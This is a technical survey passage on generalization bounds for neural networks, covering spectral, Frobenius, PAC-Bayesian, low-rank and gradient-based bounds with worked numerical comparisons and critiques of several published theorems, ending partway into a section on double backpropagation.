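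Rescaling the weights doesn't change the bound. If we double every weight in one layer and halve every weight in another, the network computes the same function, and $P$ and $C$ stay the same. If we double only the last layer, $P$ doubles, but all the margins double too, so we can double $\gamma$ to compensate.

We can also measure each layer's distance from a reference matrix, which must be fixed before seeing the data, instead of from zero. In the cover, a reference matrix only shifts every approximation by the same amount, so $b_i$ becomes the sum of the row lengths of the difference between $W_i$ and its reference matrix, while $s_i$ remains the spectral norm of $W_i$. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

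### Frobenius norms and peeling

Bounds in terms of Frobenius norms come from a different proof, which removes the layers one at a time and is known as peeling. Let the network have one output, and let $F_i$ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, removing the last layer leaves a factor of $F_k$ and the length of the vector

$$\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma_j\,\phi\big(W_{k-1}\,g(x_j)\big),$$

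where $g$ is the part of the network below layer $k-1$ and the $\sigma_j$ are random signs.

The squared length of this vector is a sum over the units of the layer. If a unit has incoming weights $w$, its term is $\|w\|^2$ times the term it would have with weights of length 1, because scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The squared weight lengths add up to at most $F_{k-1}^2$, so the sum is largest when all units but one have zero weights. We can therefore replace the layer with a single unit, and its width does not enter the bound.

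The absolute value of that unit's sum costs a factor of 2, because the sum can be positive or negative. Contraction removes the ReLU, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives another factor $F_{k-1}$. Repeating this for every layer gives a complexity of order

$$\frac{2^k M}{\sqrt n}\,F_1F_2\cdots F_k .$$

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this bound in 2015. The factor $2^k$ makes it useless for deep networks even if all the Frobenius norms are 1.

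Golowich and colleagues reduce $2^k$ to about $\sqrt k$ by peeling inside an exponential. For any random variable $Z$ and any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}Z\le\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}.$$

Each peeling step now doubles the expectation inside the logarithm, so $k$ steps add $k\log2/\lambda$ to the bound instead of multiplying it by $2^k$. A large $\lambda$ makes this term small but increases another term, which comes from the random fluctuations of $Z$. The best $\lambda$ gives

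$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\;\le\;\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{2k\log2}+1\Big)F_1F_2\cdots F_k .$$

The depth factor is 3.6 for five layers, where $2^k$ is 32. For 50 layers it is 9.3, and $2^k$ is about $10^{15}$.

The same method works for other norms. If we limit the sum of absolute incoming weights of every unit in layer $i$ to $a_i$, the $a_i$ replace the $F_i$ and the depth factor becomes $2\sqrt{k+1+\log d}$ for $d$ inputs. The length $M$ becomes the root-mean-square size of the largest input coordinate. The resulting bound is the network version of the $\ell_\infty$ bound for linear models, and it also holds for activations that do not scale like the ReLU.

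### Removing the remaining depth factor

Golowich and colleagues consider ReLU networks with one unit in every layer after the input. With a fixed limit on the product of the weight norms, such a network of any depth computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit. Any bound with a depth factor is therefore too large for this class. For example, Bartlett and colleagues' correction factor is 354 for 50 layers.

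For other networks, bounding the product of the Frobenius norms also limits how much depth can add to complexity. A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm, with equality when the matrix has rank one. If the product of the ratios $F_i/s_i$ of these norms is bounded and the network has many layers, some early layer must have a ratio close to 1 and so be close to rank one. Golowich and colleagues replace this layer with a rank-one matrix, whose output depends on a single number. The network then consists of a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, and such functions have complexity of order $1/\sqrt n$.

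The resulting bound doesn't depend on depth, but it shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring logarithms, it improves on the bound with the factor $\sqrt k$ only when $k$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt n$, which is 100 layers for 10,000 examples. The paper also notes that a bounded product of Frobenius norms is a strong assumption, since a norm of 2 in every layer gives a product of $2^k$.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, keeps the rate $1/\sqrt n$ and replaces $\sqrt k$ with

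$$15\sqrt{1+\frac{s_1}{F_1}+\frac{s_1s_2}{F_1F_2}+\cdots+\frac{s_1\cdots s_{k-1}}{F_1\cdots F_{k-1}}} .$$

The proof peels the layers in blocks and starts a new exponential after each block. The fluctuations at each restart depend on the product of the spectral norms so far, which is often much smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms. For orthogonal layers of width 100, every ratio $s_i/F_i$ is 0.1, and the whole factor is at most 15.8 for any depth. Sellke describes the bound as never worse than the earlier one, which is true up to constants. With the printed constants, the new bound is smaller in this example from 159 layers on.

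### A PAC-Bayesian proof

In 2018, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro published a spectral bound whose proof adds random noise to the weights. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out the steps of the proof in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*.

PAC-Bayesian theorems bound the average gap of a network with random weights. The bound depends on the relative entropy $H$ of the distribution of the weights with respect to a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Suppose that the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the random weights are the trained weights plus Gaussian noise of the same variance. Then

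$$H=\frac{F_1^2+\cdots+F_k^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $F_i$ is now the Frobenius norm of the trained matrix $W_i$. More noise therefore means a smaller $H$. If the noise has at least an even chance of changing every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on all inputs, the theorem also applies to the trained network without noise:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training margins}\le\gamma\;+\;4\sqrt{\frac{H+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

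How much noise the network tolerates depends on its sensitivity to the weights. If we add a matrix $U_i$ with spectral norm at most $s_i/k$ to each layer, the output changes by at most

$$e\,M P\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\|U_i\|}{s_i},$$

where $M$ is now the largest input length and $e=2.718\ldots$ A Gaussian matrix of width $m$ has spectral norm of about $\sigma\sqrt m$, up to a logarithm. Choosing the largest tolerable $\sigma$ gives a bound of the same form as Bartlett and colleagues', but with $C$ replaced by

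$$k\sqrt m\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{F_i^2}{s_i^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues show that this factor is never smaller than $C$. This follows because the sum of a matrix's $m$ row lengths is at most $\sqrt m$ times its Frobenius norm, and because $(\sum c_i^{2/3})^{3/2}$ is at most $k(\sum c_i^2)^{1/2}$ for any $k$ non-negative numbers $c_i$. The two factors are equal when all rows of each matrix have the same length and all layers have the same ratio $F_i/s_i$.

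### Five layers of width 100

None of these norms is best for every network. The following table compares the bounds for a network with five layers of width 100, each with spectral norm 1. It omits constants, logarithms, the input length and the margin.

| Factor in the bound | Orthogonal layers | Rank one, equal rows | Rank one, one non-zero row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms, $P$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
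| Spectral norms and row lengths, $PC$ | 1,118 | 112 | 11 |
| PAC-Bayesian | 1,118 | 112 | 112 |
| Frobenius norms, $\sqrt k\,F_1\cdots F_k$ | 223,607 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

An orthogonal matrix of width 100 has Frobenius norm 10, so the product of the norms over five such layers is 100,000. The spectral bound sums the row lengths of the layers, so the width counts only once. For rank-one layers, the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, and the Frobenius bound is the smallest of the three because its depth factor is $\sqrt k$ instead of $k^{3/2}$.

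For a case between these extremes, suppose each layer has rank $r$, non-zero singular values equal to 1, and rows of equal length. The Frobenius bound is then smaller than the spectral bound up to rank 7. The Frobenius factor is 290 at rank 7 and 405 at rank 8, while the spectral factor is 296 at rank 7 and 316 at rank 8.

### Lower bounds on depth dependence

A bound that depends only on limits on the layers' norms must contain the product of those limits. Bartlett and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with $P$ at most $r$ have Rademacher complexity at least of order $Mr/\sqrt n$ on any training inputs. This holds because the class contains networks that behave like a linear model with weight norm $r$. (The printed inequality lacks a factor of $1/n$ that the paper's definition of complexity requires.)

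When the Frobenius norms are bounded, Golowich and colleagues find data and a loss for which the complexity is at least of order $MF_1\cdots F_k/\sqrt n$, so their upper bound is too large by at most a factor of order $\sqrt k$. When the spectral norms are bounded instead, the corresponding lower bound contains the factor $\sqrt m$ from the start of this section. For networks with more than one layer, their construction uses activations that act on the whole vector at once, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

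None of these lower bounds contains a depth factor. Sellke cites the theorem of Golowich and colleagues as proof that bounds based on spectral norms must depend on depth, but the factor in that theorem is the width. These results therefore leave open whether the $k^{3/2}$ in the spectral bound is necessary or comes from the proof.

### Bounds for matrices of low rank

Trained weight matrices are often close to low rank, and the spectral bound makes only limited use of this. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, explain the tendency with networks that have no activation functions. If $k$ layers multiply to a matrix $A$ with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, the smallest possible sum of their squared Frobenius norms is

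$$k\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/k}.$$

Weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, therefore penalises this sum. In a deep network, all non-zero singular values contribute almost equally to it. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the sum with two layers and 0.63 with 20 layers, whereas a singular value of 1 always contributes 1. So as depth increases, the penalty approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank.

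Their bound replaces the rank with the sum of $\sigma_i^p$ over the singular values of each weight matrix, for any $p$ between 0 and 2. At $p=0$ the sum is the rank, and at $p=2$ it is the squared Frobenius norm. To cover one layer, they split its weight matrix into two parts, with singular values above and below a threshold $\tau$. The first part has low rank because only a few singular values can exceed $\tau$, so a grid on its free parameters covers it. The second part has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based cover is enough. The best threshold balances the sizes of the two covers.

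For $p=0$, the number of examples needed is of order $mrk^2$, up to logarithms, for $k$ layers of width $m$ and rank $r$. Counting all parameters would give $m^2k^2$. The product of the spectral norms, $P$, appears only inside the logarithms. If every layer in a five-layer network has spectral norm 2 instead of 1, $P$ rises from 1 to 32. Bartlett and colleagues' bound then requires about 1,000 times as many examples, while the rank-based bound hardly changes.

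For larger $p$, very small singular values no longer count fully, but the norms and the width matter more. Apart from a common factor of $k/n$, the squared bound is a sum over layers of

$$\Big(\frac{2kMP}{\gamma}\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\Big(\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^p}{s^p}\Big)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}(2m)^{1+\frac{p}{p+2}} .$$

Take a layer of width 100 with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.01, in a network of five layers with $M=\gamma=1$.

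| | $p=0$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the layer if $P=1$ | 20,000 | 8,600 | 28,000 |
| Contribution of the layer if $P=32$ | 20,000 | 87,000 | 910,000 |

The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once, and $p$ can differ between layers, so we can choose the best values after training.

The disadvantage is that width and depth appear explicitly in the bound, even when the matrices have very small norms. For the five layers of the earlier comparison, the factor at $p=0$ is about 707 for orthogonal layers and 71 for rank-one layers. For orthogonal layers this improves on the spectral bound, but for rank-one layers the Frobenius bound is still about 30 times smaller. Measuring distance from a random initialization usually doesn't help, because the difference between the trained and initial matrices need not have low rank. Ledent and colleagues therefore recommend zero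 as the reference matrix.

An earlier bound for low-rank networks contains a constant raised to the power $k$, the number of layers. Ledent and colleagues put this constant at 11 or more, so for five layers the factor is at least 161,000. Their own bound avoids such a factor but contains more logarithms.

### Noise adapted to the network

The noise in the 2018 proof has the same variance in every direction, although a network may be much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Yi and colleagues let the variance depend on the direction. They choose a matrix $A$ such that adding noise $u$ to the weights changes no score by more than $\|Au\|$. They then minimise an upper bound on the relative entropy, which gives less noise in the directions with high sensitivity under $A$.

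The new bound depends on the choice of $A$. If $A$ treats all weights within a layer alike, the factor inside the square root is $k^2m^2$, compared with $k^2m\ln(km)$ in the 2018 bound. For five layers of width 100, the new bound is about four times as large as the 2018 bound. If only $K$ directions in each layer matter, the factor is $k^2K$. For the same network with $K=10$, the new bound is about one eighth of the 2018 bound. For convolutional networks, other choices of $A$ account for the same filter weights being applied at every position.

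The low-rank case makes a strong assumption, because $\|Au\|$ must bound the change in output for every permitted input. In a linear model $w\cdot x$ with inputs of length up to $M$, noise $u$ changes the output by $M\|u\|$ when the input has length $M$ and points in the direction of $u$. Every nonzero $u$ therefore changes the output for some input, so $A$ must have full rank. The low-rank bound can apply if the inputs span only a few dimensions. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a network without the assumed structure needs the looser, general bound.

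### Distance from the initialization

Bartlett and colleagues measure the distance from a reference matrix by row lengths. The Frobenius distance is the natural measure for gradient descent, which treats the weights as one long vector. Magen and Shamir show that for a general Lipschitz function of $Wx$, limiting the Frobenius distance from a non-zero matrix $W_0$ gives no bound independent of the network's size. For any $n$, they construct a $W_0$ with small spectral norm and a single function with Lipschitz constant 1, such that matrices within Frobenius distance 1 of $W_0$ can produce every pattern of labels on $n$ points.

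In the construction, $W_0$ maps each input to a vector that identifies its position in the list of points. The change to $W_0$ adds the same vector to every output, and this vector contains the desired labels of all $n$ points. The fixed function uses the position to look up the right label. If $W_0=0$, the positions would have to come from the change itself. A size-independent bound exists in this case, but it requires a sample size exponential in the squared Frobenius norm.

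A similar construction works with convex losses, giving another case where learning succeeds without uniform convergence. After one pass over $n$ examples with inputs of length at most 1, stochastic gradient descent has an expected risk at most $FK/\sqrt n$ above the best possible, where $F$ is the permitted Frobenius distance and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction.

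Magen and Shamir obtain a bound for networks with one hidden layer whose activation acts on each unit separately and has a Lipschitz derivative. The required sample size is polynomial in the norms and independent of the width and input dimension, for any initialization $W_0$ with bounded spectral norm. The bound doesn't cover the ReLU, whose derivative is not Lipschitz. They don't know whether the Lipschitz-derivative assumption is necessary, and they leave deeper networks with non-zero initialization as an open problem.

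## Bounds that use the gradient at and around the data

Bounds that use the product of layer norms allow for the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) reports an experiment with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The product of the network's weight norms reached about $10^{50}$. No bound containing such a factor is useful, so several authors have tried to replace it with gradients measured at the data.

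The true Lipschitz constant can also be much larger than these gradients, and depth increases the difference. If each of 20 layers has slope 1 at typical inputs and slope 2 at a few unusual ones, the network has slope 1 on typical data, but its slope elsewhere could be as high as $2^{20}$, about a million.

### Flat at the data, steep in between

Small gradients at the training points alone guarantee nothing. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let the loss be

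$$f(x)=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ D(x)/r-1\}\}.$$

The loss is 0 within distance $r$ of a training input, 1 beyond distance $2r$, and linear in between. With 1,000 training inputs and $r=0.00001$, the empirical risk is zero, and so is the gradient at every training input. The regions where the loss is below 1 cover at most 4% of the interval, so the true risk is at least 0.96. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of at most 4,000 units can compute this function.

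The function's Lipschitz constant is 100,000, and its root-mean-square gradient norm over the population is about 14,000. Both quantities reflect the steep stretches, but the gradient norm at the sample does not. A bound based on gradients at the data therefore needs another assumption to control the function between data points.

### Wei and Ma's augmented loss

Restricting the class to networks with small gradients on the sample would break the symmetrisation argument, as it did for Wu and Li. Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, change the loss instead of the class. For a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, they define

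$$\tilde\ell=1+(\ell-1)\prod_j I_j ,$$

where each $I_j$ is a soft indicator. It equals 1 if some quantity, such as the norm of a Jacobian, is at most a chosen level $\kappa$. It falls linearly to 0 as the quantity rises to $2\kappa$. The augmented loss $\tilde\ell$ is never smaller than $\ell$, and the two agree wherever every quantity is within its level. If this holds at all training examples, the gap of $\ell$ is at most the gap of $\tilde\ell$.

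The augmented loss must be Lipschitz everywhere, including between the data points. Suppose $\ell$ depends on one variable, its second derivative is at most $\beta$, and the only indicator limits $|\ell'|$. By the product rule, $\tilde\ell$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\kappa+\beta/\kappa$. The second term comes from the indicator, which changes quickly if the slope does. This bound doesn't help in one variable, because any such function on the whole line with values between 0 and 1 already has slope at most $\sqrt\beta$.

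The method helps with deep networks, whose overall smoothness constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every layer is smooth. Wei and Ma first tried indicators for the derivative of the loss with respect to each hidden layer. By the chain rule, each of these derivatives is a product of Jacobians that all depend on the hidden layers, so its rate of change is hard to bound. They instead use indicators to limit the Jacobian between every pair of layers. A change in a product of Jacobians can then be written as a sum of terms, each of which is the change in one factor multiplied by Jacobians that the indicators keep small. A network with five weight matrices needs 45 of these indicators, because the paper counts activations as separate layers.

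The proof covers the layers and their derivatives, then applies Dudley's integral. Let $J\ge1$ be the largest spectral norm of any layer-to-layer Jacobian at a training example, and $t\ge1$ the largest length of a training input or hidden layer. For networks with $k$ weight matrices that classify every training example correctly with margin at least $\gamma$, the simplified theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

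$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\tilde O\Big(\frac{(J/\gamma+k^3J^2)\,t\,B+k^2J\,U}{\sqrt n}+k\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

Here $B=(1+\sum b_i^{2/3})^{3/2}$, where $b_i$ is the sum of the row lengths of layer $i$, and $U$ is the same expression with the sum of the absolute weights in place of $b_i$. The bound has no separate remainder of order $1/n$.

The dependence on depth is now polynomial but still strong. Suppose each weight matrix is a $100 \times 100$ diagonal matrix with diagonal entries $\pm2$, and the activations have slope one half on the training data, so $J=2$. If we set $t=\gamma=1$ and ignore constants and logarithms, this bound is smaller than Bartlett and colleagues' spectral bound only for networks with at least 15 layers. At 50 layers it is about a billion times smaller.

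The bound controls the network between data points by assuming that the activation has a Lipschitz derivative. This excludes the ReLU, whose slope can jump right next to a training point. Wei and Ma sketch a version for ReLU networks, but it also contains the inverses of the inputs to the activations, and these can be very large. The bound also depends on the layer-to-layer Jacobians. In the one-dimensional example, the input gradient is zero at the data, but the Jacobian of the output layer is its weight vector, which has norm about 6 million. A smoothed version of that network would therefore get a very large bound.

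Wei and Ma trained a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 in settings that usually hurt generalization. They penalised the squared gradient of the margin with respect to hidden layers, but only where it exceeded 0.1.

| Setting | Test error without penalty | Test error with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| No data augmentation | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 6.20% | 5.57% |

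The penalty helped in all three, but the ordinary training recipe without it reached 4.43%. The paper reports no run that adds the penalty to that recipe. It also plots the leading part of the bound, which is the sum over blocks of hidden-layer norm times Jacobian norm, divided by the margin. The largest values were far higher for a network trained without batch normalisation.

### A separate Lipschitz constant in each cell

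Another approach divides the input space into $N$ cells before seeing the data. Let $p_i$ be the probability of cell $i$, $n_i$ the number of training examples in it, and $\bar f_i$ their average loss. The gap of any loss $f$ is then

$$\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{cell }i]-\bar f_i\big)+\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{cell }i].$$

The first sum depends on how much the loss varies within the occupied cells. It is at most $\sum(n_i/n)\lambda_iL_i$, where $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the average distance between a training example in the cell and a random point of the cell. The second sum is the error from cells with too many or too few examples for their probability. For losses between 0 and $C$, it is at most $C$ times the total probability missing from under-represented cells, whichever model training selects.

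Than bounds this error using the number $T$ of occupied cells. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\lambda_iL_i+C(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\log(2N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2C\,T\log(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The theorem follows from a more general one in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), by Than, Phan and Vu, which uses the average change of the loss within a cell instead of $\lambda_iL_i$. An earlier version of the theory, in *Generalization of GANs and overparameterized models under Lipschitz continuity* (2021), used one Lipschitz constant for the whole space.

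Local constants help if the loss is steep in only a few places. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the interval is split into 100 equal cells, and the loss is flat except for a stretch of slope 100 inside one cell. The average distance between two points in a cell is 1/300, so the first term of the bound is 0.33 with a single Lipschitz constant and about 0.0033 with local constants. With a million examples, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the other terms still add up to 0.071, which is larger than the first term with local constants.

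In high dimension, the number of cells becomes the main problem. With 50,000 examples, keeping the last two terms below 0.5 allows only about 180 cells if every cell is occupied. A grid of 180 cells can halve the range of at most seven of the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image, so examples in the same cell are still far apart. With one example per cell, the last term alone exceeds 1.

Than contrasts this with a 2023 bound by Hou and colleagues, which contains $\sqrt{N/n}$ and a global Lipschitz constant, and concludes that replacing $N$ with $T$ avoids the curse of dimensionality. This is true only when the data occupy few cells. For uniform data on a $d$-dimensional cube, the function that gives each point's distance to the nearest training input has Lipschitz constant 1 in every cell and a generalization gap of order $n^{-1/d}$. The decomposition also holds for this function, so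 no choice of cells can give a faster rate.

The assumption about what happens between data points is explicit here because $L_i$ covers the whole cell, not only its training examples. In the one-dimensional example, the occupied cells contain slopes of 100,000. A cell with inputs from two classes can also cause problems because the loss may jump where the label changes.

A corollary allows the loss to be discontinuous on a set of probability zero, provided that the set is fixed before the sample is drawn. This condition is needed because the memorising classifier from the first section has a gap of one half, even though its loss is constant on each half of the interval except at the stored training inputs, which have probability zero.

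Than uses the theorem to explain why normalisation layers improve generalization. These layers divide their inputs by a standard deviation, which often grows during training. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 20 batch-normalisation layers contributed a combined factor of about $10^{-25}$. The weight-norm product was $10^{50}$, so the product of the two is still about $10^{25}$. Than's bound for normalised networks uses this product in every cell, so it loses the advantage of local constants. The paper does not evaluate the bound numerically.

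### Dividing the margin by its gradient

A classifier's margin means little without its gradient, since a margin of 1 with slope 100 can disappear after a step of 0.01. The gradient-normalised margin is therefore

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\|\nabla\,\text{margin}\|+10^{-6}},$$

which approximates the distance to the decision boundary. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, prove a bound for it. They fix the first part of the network, which turns inputs into features, and bound the test error by three terms:

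- the share of training examples with normalised margin at most $\gamma$;
- $1/\gamma$ times an average over classes of $\Lambda_cV_c$, where $\Lambda_c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the normalised margin in the features, and $V_c$ is the expected Wasserstein distance between two independent samples of features from class $c$;
- a confidence term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

The proof follows the symmetrisation argument until just before random signs are added, then applies Kantorovich duality to the two samples. $V_c$ is small if the features of a class lie close together, but in general it shrinks slowly, at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is now the feature dimension.

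The constant $\Lambda_c$ must cover the whole domain because flat regions have huge normalised margins. Where the gradient is zero, a margin of 1 becomes 1,000,000. But for ReLU networks $\Lambda_c$ is usually infinite, because the gradient jumps at every kink and makes the normalised margin jump too.

In their experiments, Chuang and colleagues replaced $\Lambda_c$ with an estimate and tested how well different margins predict the generalization gap. They used eight tasks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization, which scores a measure by its mutual information with the gap. The scores below are averages over the eight tasks, and higher is better.

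| Margin | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unnormalised | 5.3 |
| Divided by the product of spectral norms | 2.4 |
| Gradient-normalised, first layer | 11.6 |
| Gradient-normalised, also divided by the estimate of $\Lambda_cV_c$, first layer | 17.4 |
| Gradient-normalised, also divided by total feature variance, first layer | 17.3 |

Gradients predicted the gap much better than spectral norms did. Dividing by the feature variance, which no theorem justifies, worked about as well as the version derived from the bound. The scores varied widely, from 0.6 to 44.6 for the version derived from the bound.

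### Geometric complexity

The one-dimensional example had a large gradient norm over the population, which suggests using that norm to control the function between data points. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2023) does this for networks with $k$ outputs. Geometric complexity is the expected squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the network's outputs before the final activation. For one output it equals $G(f)^2$.

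The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy the Poincaré inequality, with a constant $\rho$ in place of $\tau/2$. For all networks with geometric complexity at most $a_1$ and mean output of length at most $a_2$, it states that

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training margins}\le\gamma\;+\;\frac{36\sqrt{k\pi}}{\gamma n}\Big(a_2+\sqrt{\frac{a_1\rho}{\delta}}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

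The complexity term is of order $1/n$, but the class includes constant functions between $-a_2$ and $a_2$, whose Rademacher complexity is about $0.8\,a_2/\sqrt n$. At 178 examples, with $a_1$ close to zero and a single output, this already exceeds the complexity claimed in the proof. The mistake is in the covering argument. The proof covers the interval that contains a typical output value, but Dudley's integral requires a cover of the vectors of outputs on all $n$ examples.

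The theorem itself is false in three or more dimensions. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the three-dimensional unit cube, with random labels $\pm1$, and the function is zero except on a cone of radius $r=10^{-8}$ and height 2 around each of 10,000 training inputs, with the sign of that input's label. Every training margin is 2. The squared slope is $4/r^2$, but each cone covers a volume of only about $4.2\,r^3$, so the geometric complexity is about 0.0017. With $\gamma=1$, $a_1=a_2=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the paper's bound for two classes is 0.041, but the true error is one half because the function is zero at almost every new input. The counterexample still holds if the cones are rounded off to make them differentiable.

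In one dimension such narrow peaks would have a huge gradient norm, but in higher dimensions they occupy too little volume to contribute much to it. The Poincaré inequality limits how much a function varies over the population, but a learner can still choose the function's values at the training points. Gao's gradient theorem avoids this problem by including the complexity of the class and the smoothness constant, which is at least of order $1/r^2=10^{16}$ for the rounded cones.

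The paper also bounds the population geometric complexity of an $L$-Lipschitz function by its sample value plus a term of order $L/\sqrt n$, but the proof gives $L^2/\sqrt n$ for this term.

Its experiments still suggest a link between gradients and generalization. Munn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, using both true and random labels. In all four cases, geometric complexity and the difference between training and test accuracy rose together during training. Dividing geometric complexity by the margin removed most of its growth. The evidence consists of rescaled curves, with no correlation coefficients.

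### Gradient norms in a PAC-Bayesian bound

Adi, Nemcovsky and colleagues (2020), in *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification*, avoid covering a class of functions by averaging over random weights. Their starting point is a PAC-Bayesian theorem for losses that may be unbounded. For any fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{average gap}\;\le\;\frac{A_\lambda+H+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda},\qquad A_\lambda=\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(R(w)-R_S(w))} .$$

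The gap is averaged over the learned distribution of weights, and $H$ is that distribution's relative entropy, as in the earlier PAC-Bayesian bound. The expectation in $A_\lambda$ is over samples and over weights $w$ drawn from the prior.

To bound $A_\lambda$, Adi and colleagues assume that the inputs of each class are Gaussian and use a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. This inequality bounds how quickly $\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\alpha\ell}$ can change with $\alpha$ in terms of the input gradient of $\ell$. At $\alpha=0$ the expression equals minus the true risk, which cancels the $R(w)$ in $A_\lambda$. Only the gradient term remains. If the expected loss of every network is at most $b$, then for $\lambda\le n$

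$$A_\lambda\le\log\mathbb{E}_{w}\exp\Big(\frac{2e^b\lambda^2}{n}\,G(w)^2\Big),$$

where $G(w)$ is the root-mean-square input gradient norm of the loss for weights $w$.

The Gaussian assumption controls the loss between data points. The bound averages the gradient norm over networks drawn from the prior, so penalising the gradient of the trained network does not directly reduce $A_\lambda$. If $H$ stays bounded and $\lambda=n$, the other terms, $(H+\log(1/\delta))/\lambda$, are of order $1/n$.

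The proof applies the inequality to inputs and labels together, but the assumption covers only the inputs within each class. The label frequencies therefore need a separate term, as in Gao's bounds.

Adi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The next table shows their results for a prior variance of 0.1 and $\lambda=n$. The last column is the sum of the training loss and the terms of the bound, with $\delta=0.05$.

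| Layers | Training loss | Test loss | Bound on $A_\lambda$ | Relative entropy $H$ | Resulting bound on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.271 | infinite | 1,478 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.066 | infinite | 7,834 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.062 | 32.0 | 8,215 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.067 | 2.9 | 8,239 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.066 | 0.2 | 9,090 | 0.17 |

For comparison, guessing all ten digits with equal probability gives a loss of 2.3. The totals for three to five layers are low enough to be informative, but they are not guarantees, because images of digits are not Gaussian and the label term is missing. Almost all of the difference between the training loss and the bound comes from the relative entropy. The gradient term mainly determines whether $\lambda=n$ is possible. With $\lambda=\sqrt n$, the relative entropy alone would add 32 to the bound for two layers.

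Deeper networks have smaller gradients under the prior, but at a prior variance of 0.01, networks with three or more layers had almost no gradient and learned nothing, with their loss staying at 2.3. At a variance of 0.3, the bound on $A_\lambda$ was infinite for every depth.

### Jacobians with respect to the weights

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) also uses Jacobians at the data, but with respect to the weights. A training step changes the predictions on training and test inputs through the same weight update. Some directions in the space of training predictions have no effect on the weights during training, and the paper proves that errors in these directions do not affect test predictions. Residual training error from noisy labels therefore does not harm test predictions when it lies in these directions.

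For squared loss, the change in test predictions over a training run is a linear function of the change in training predictions, even if the Jacobians change substantially. In an experiment with substantial Jacobian changes, the predicted and actual changes on test inputs had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. This result applies to a single training run and needs no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. However, the linear function depends on Jacobians at the test inputs throughout training, so it does not give a bound from the training gradients alone.

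## Training with input-gradient penalties and Lipschitz constraints

The bounds suggest minimising the training loss plus a multiple of the Lipschitz constant or the gradient norm. Both are difficult to compute for a deep network, so practical methods use substitutes that are easier to compute. Some penalise derivatives at the training inputs, which does not guarantee a bound on them at other inputs. Others limit the norm of each weight matrix, which bounds the slope everywhere, though often very loosely. In the experiments below, the effect on test accuracy ranges from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about six.

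### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun proposed the oldest of these methods in 1991. It adds $\lambda$ times the average squared norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input to the training loss.

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass, continued down to the input, computes the input gradient $\nabla_x\ell$.
3. A second backpropagation runs through both passes, as if they formed one network of twice the depth, and gives the derivative of $\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$ with respect to the weights.

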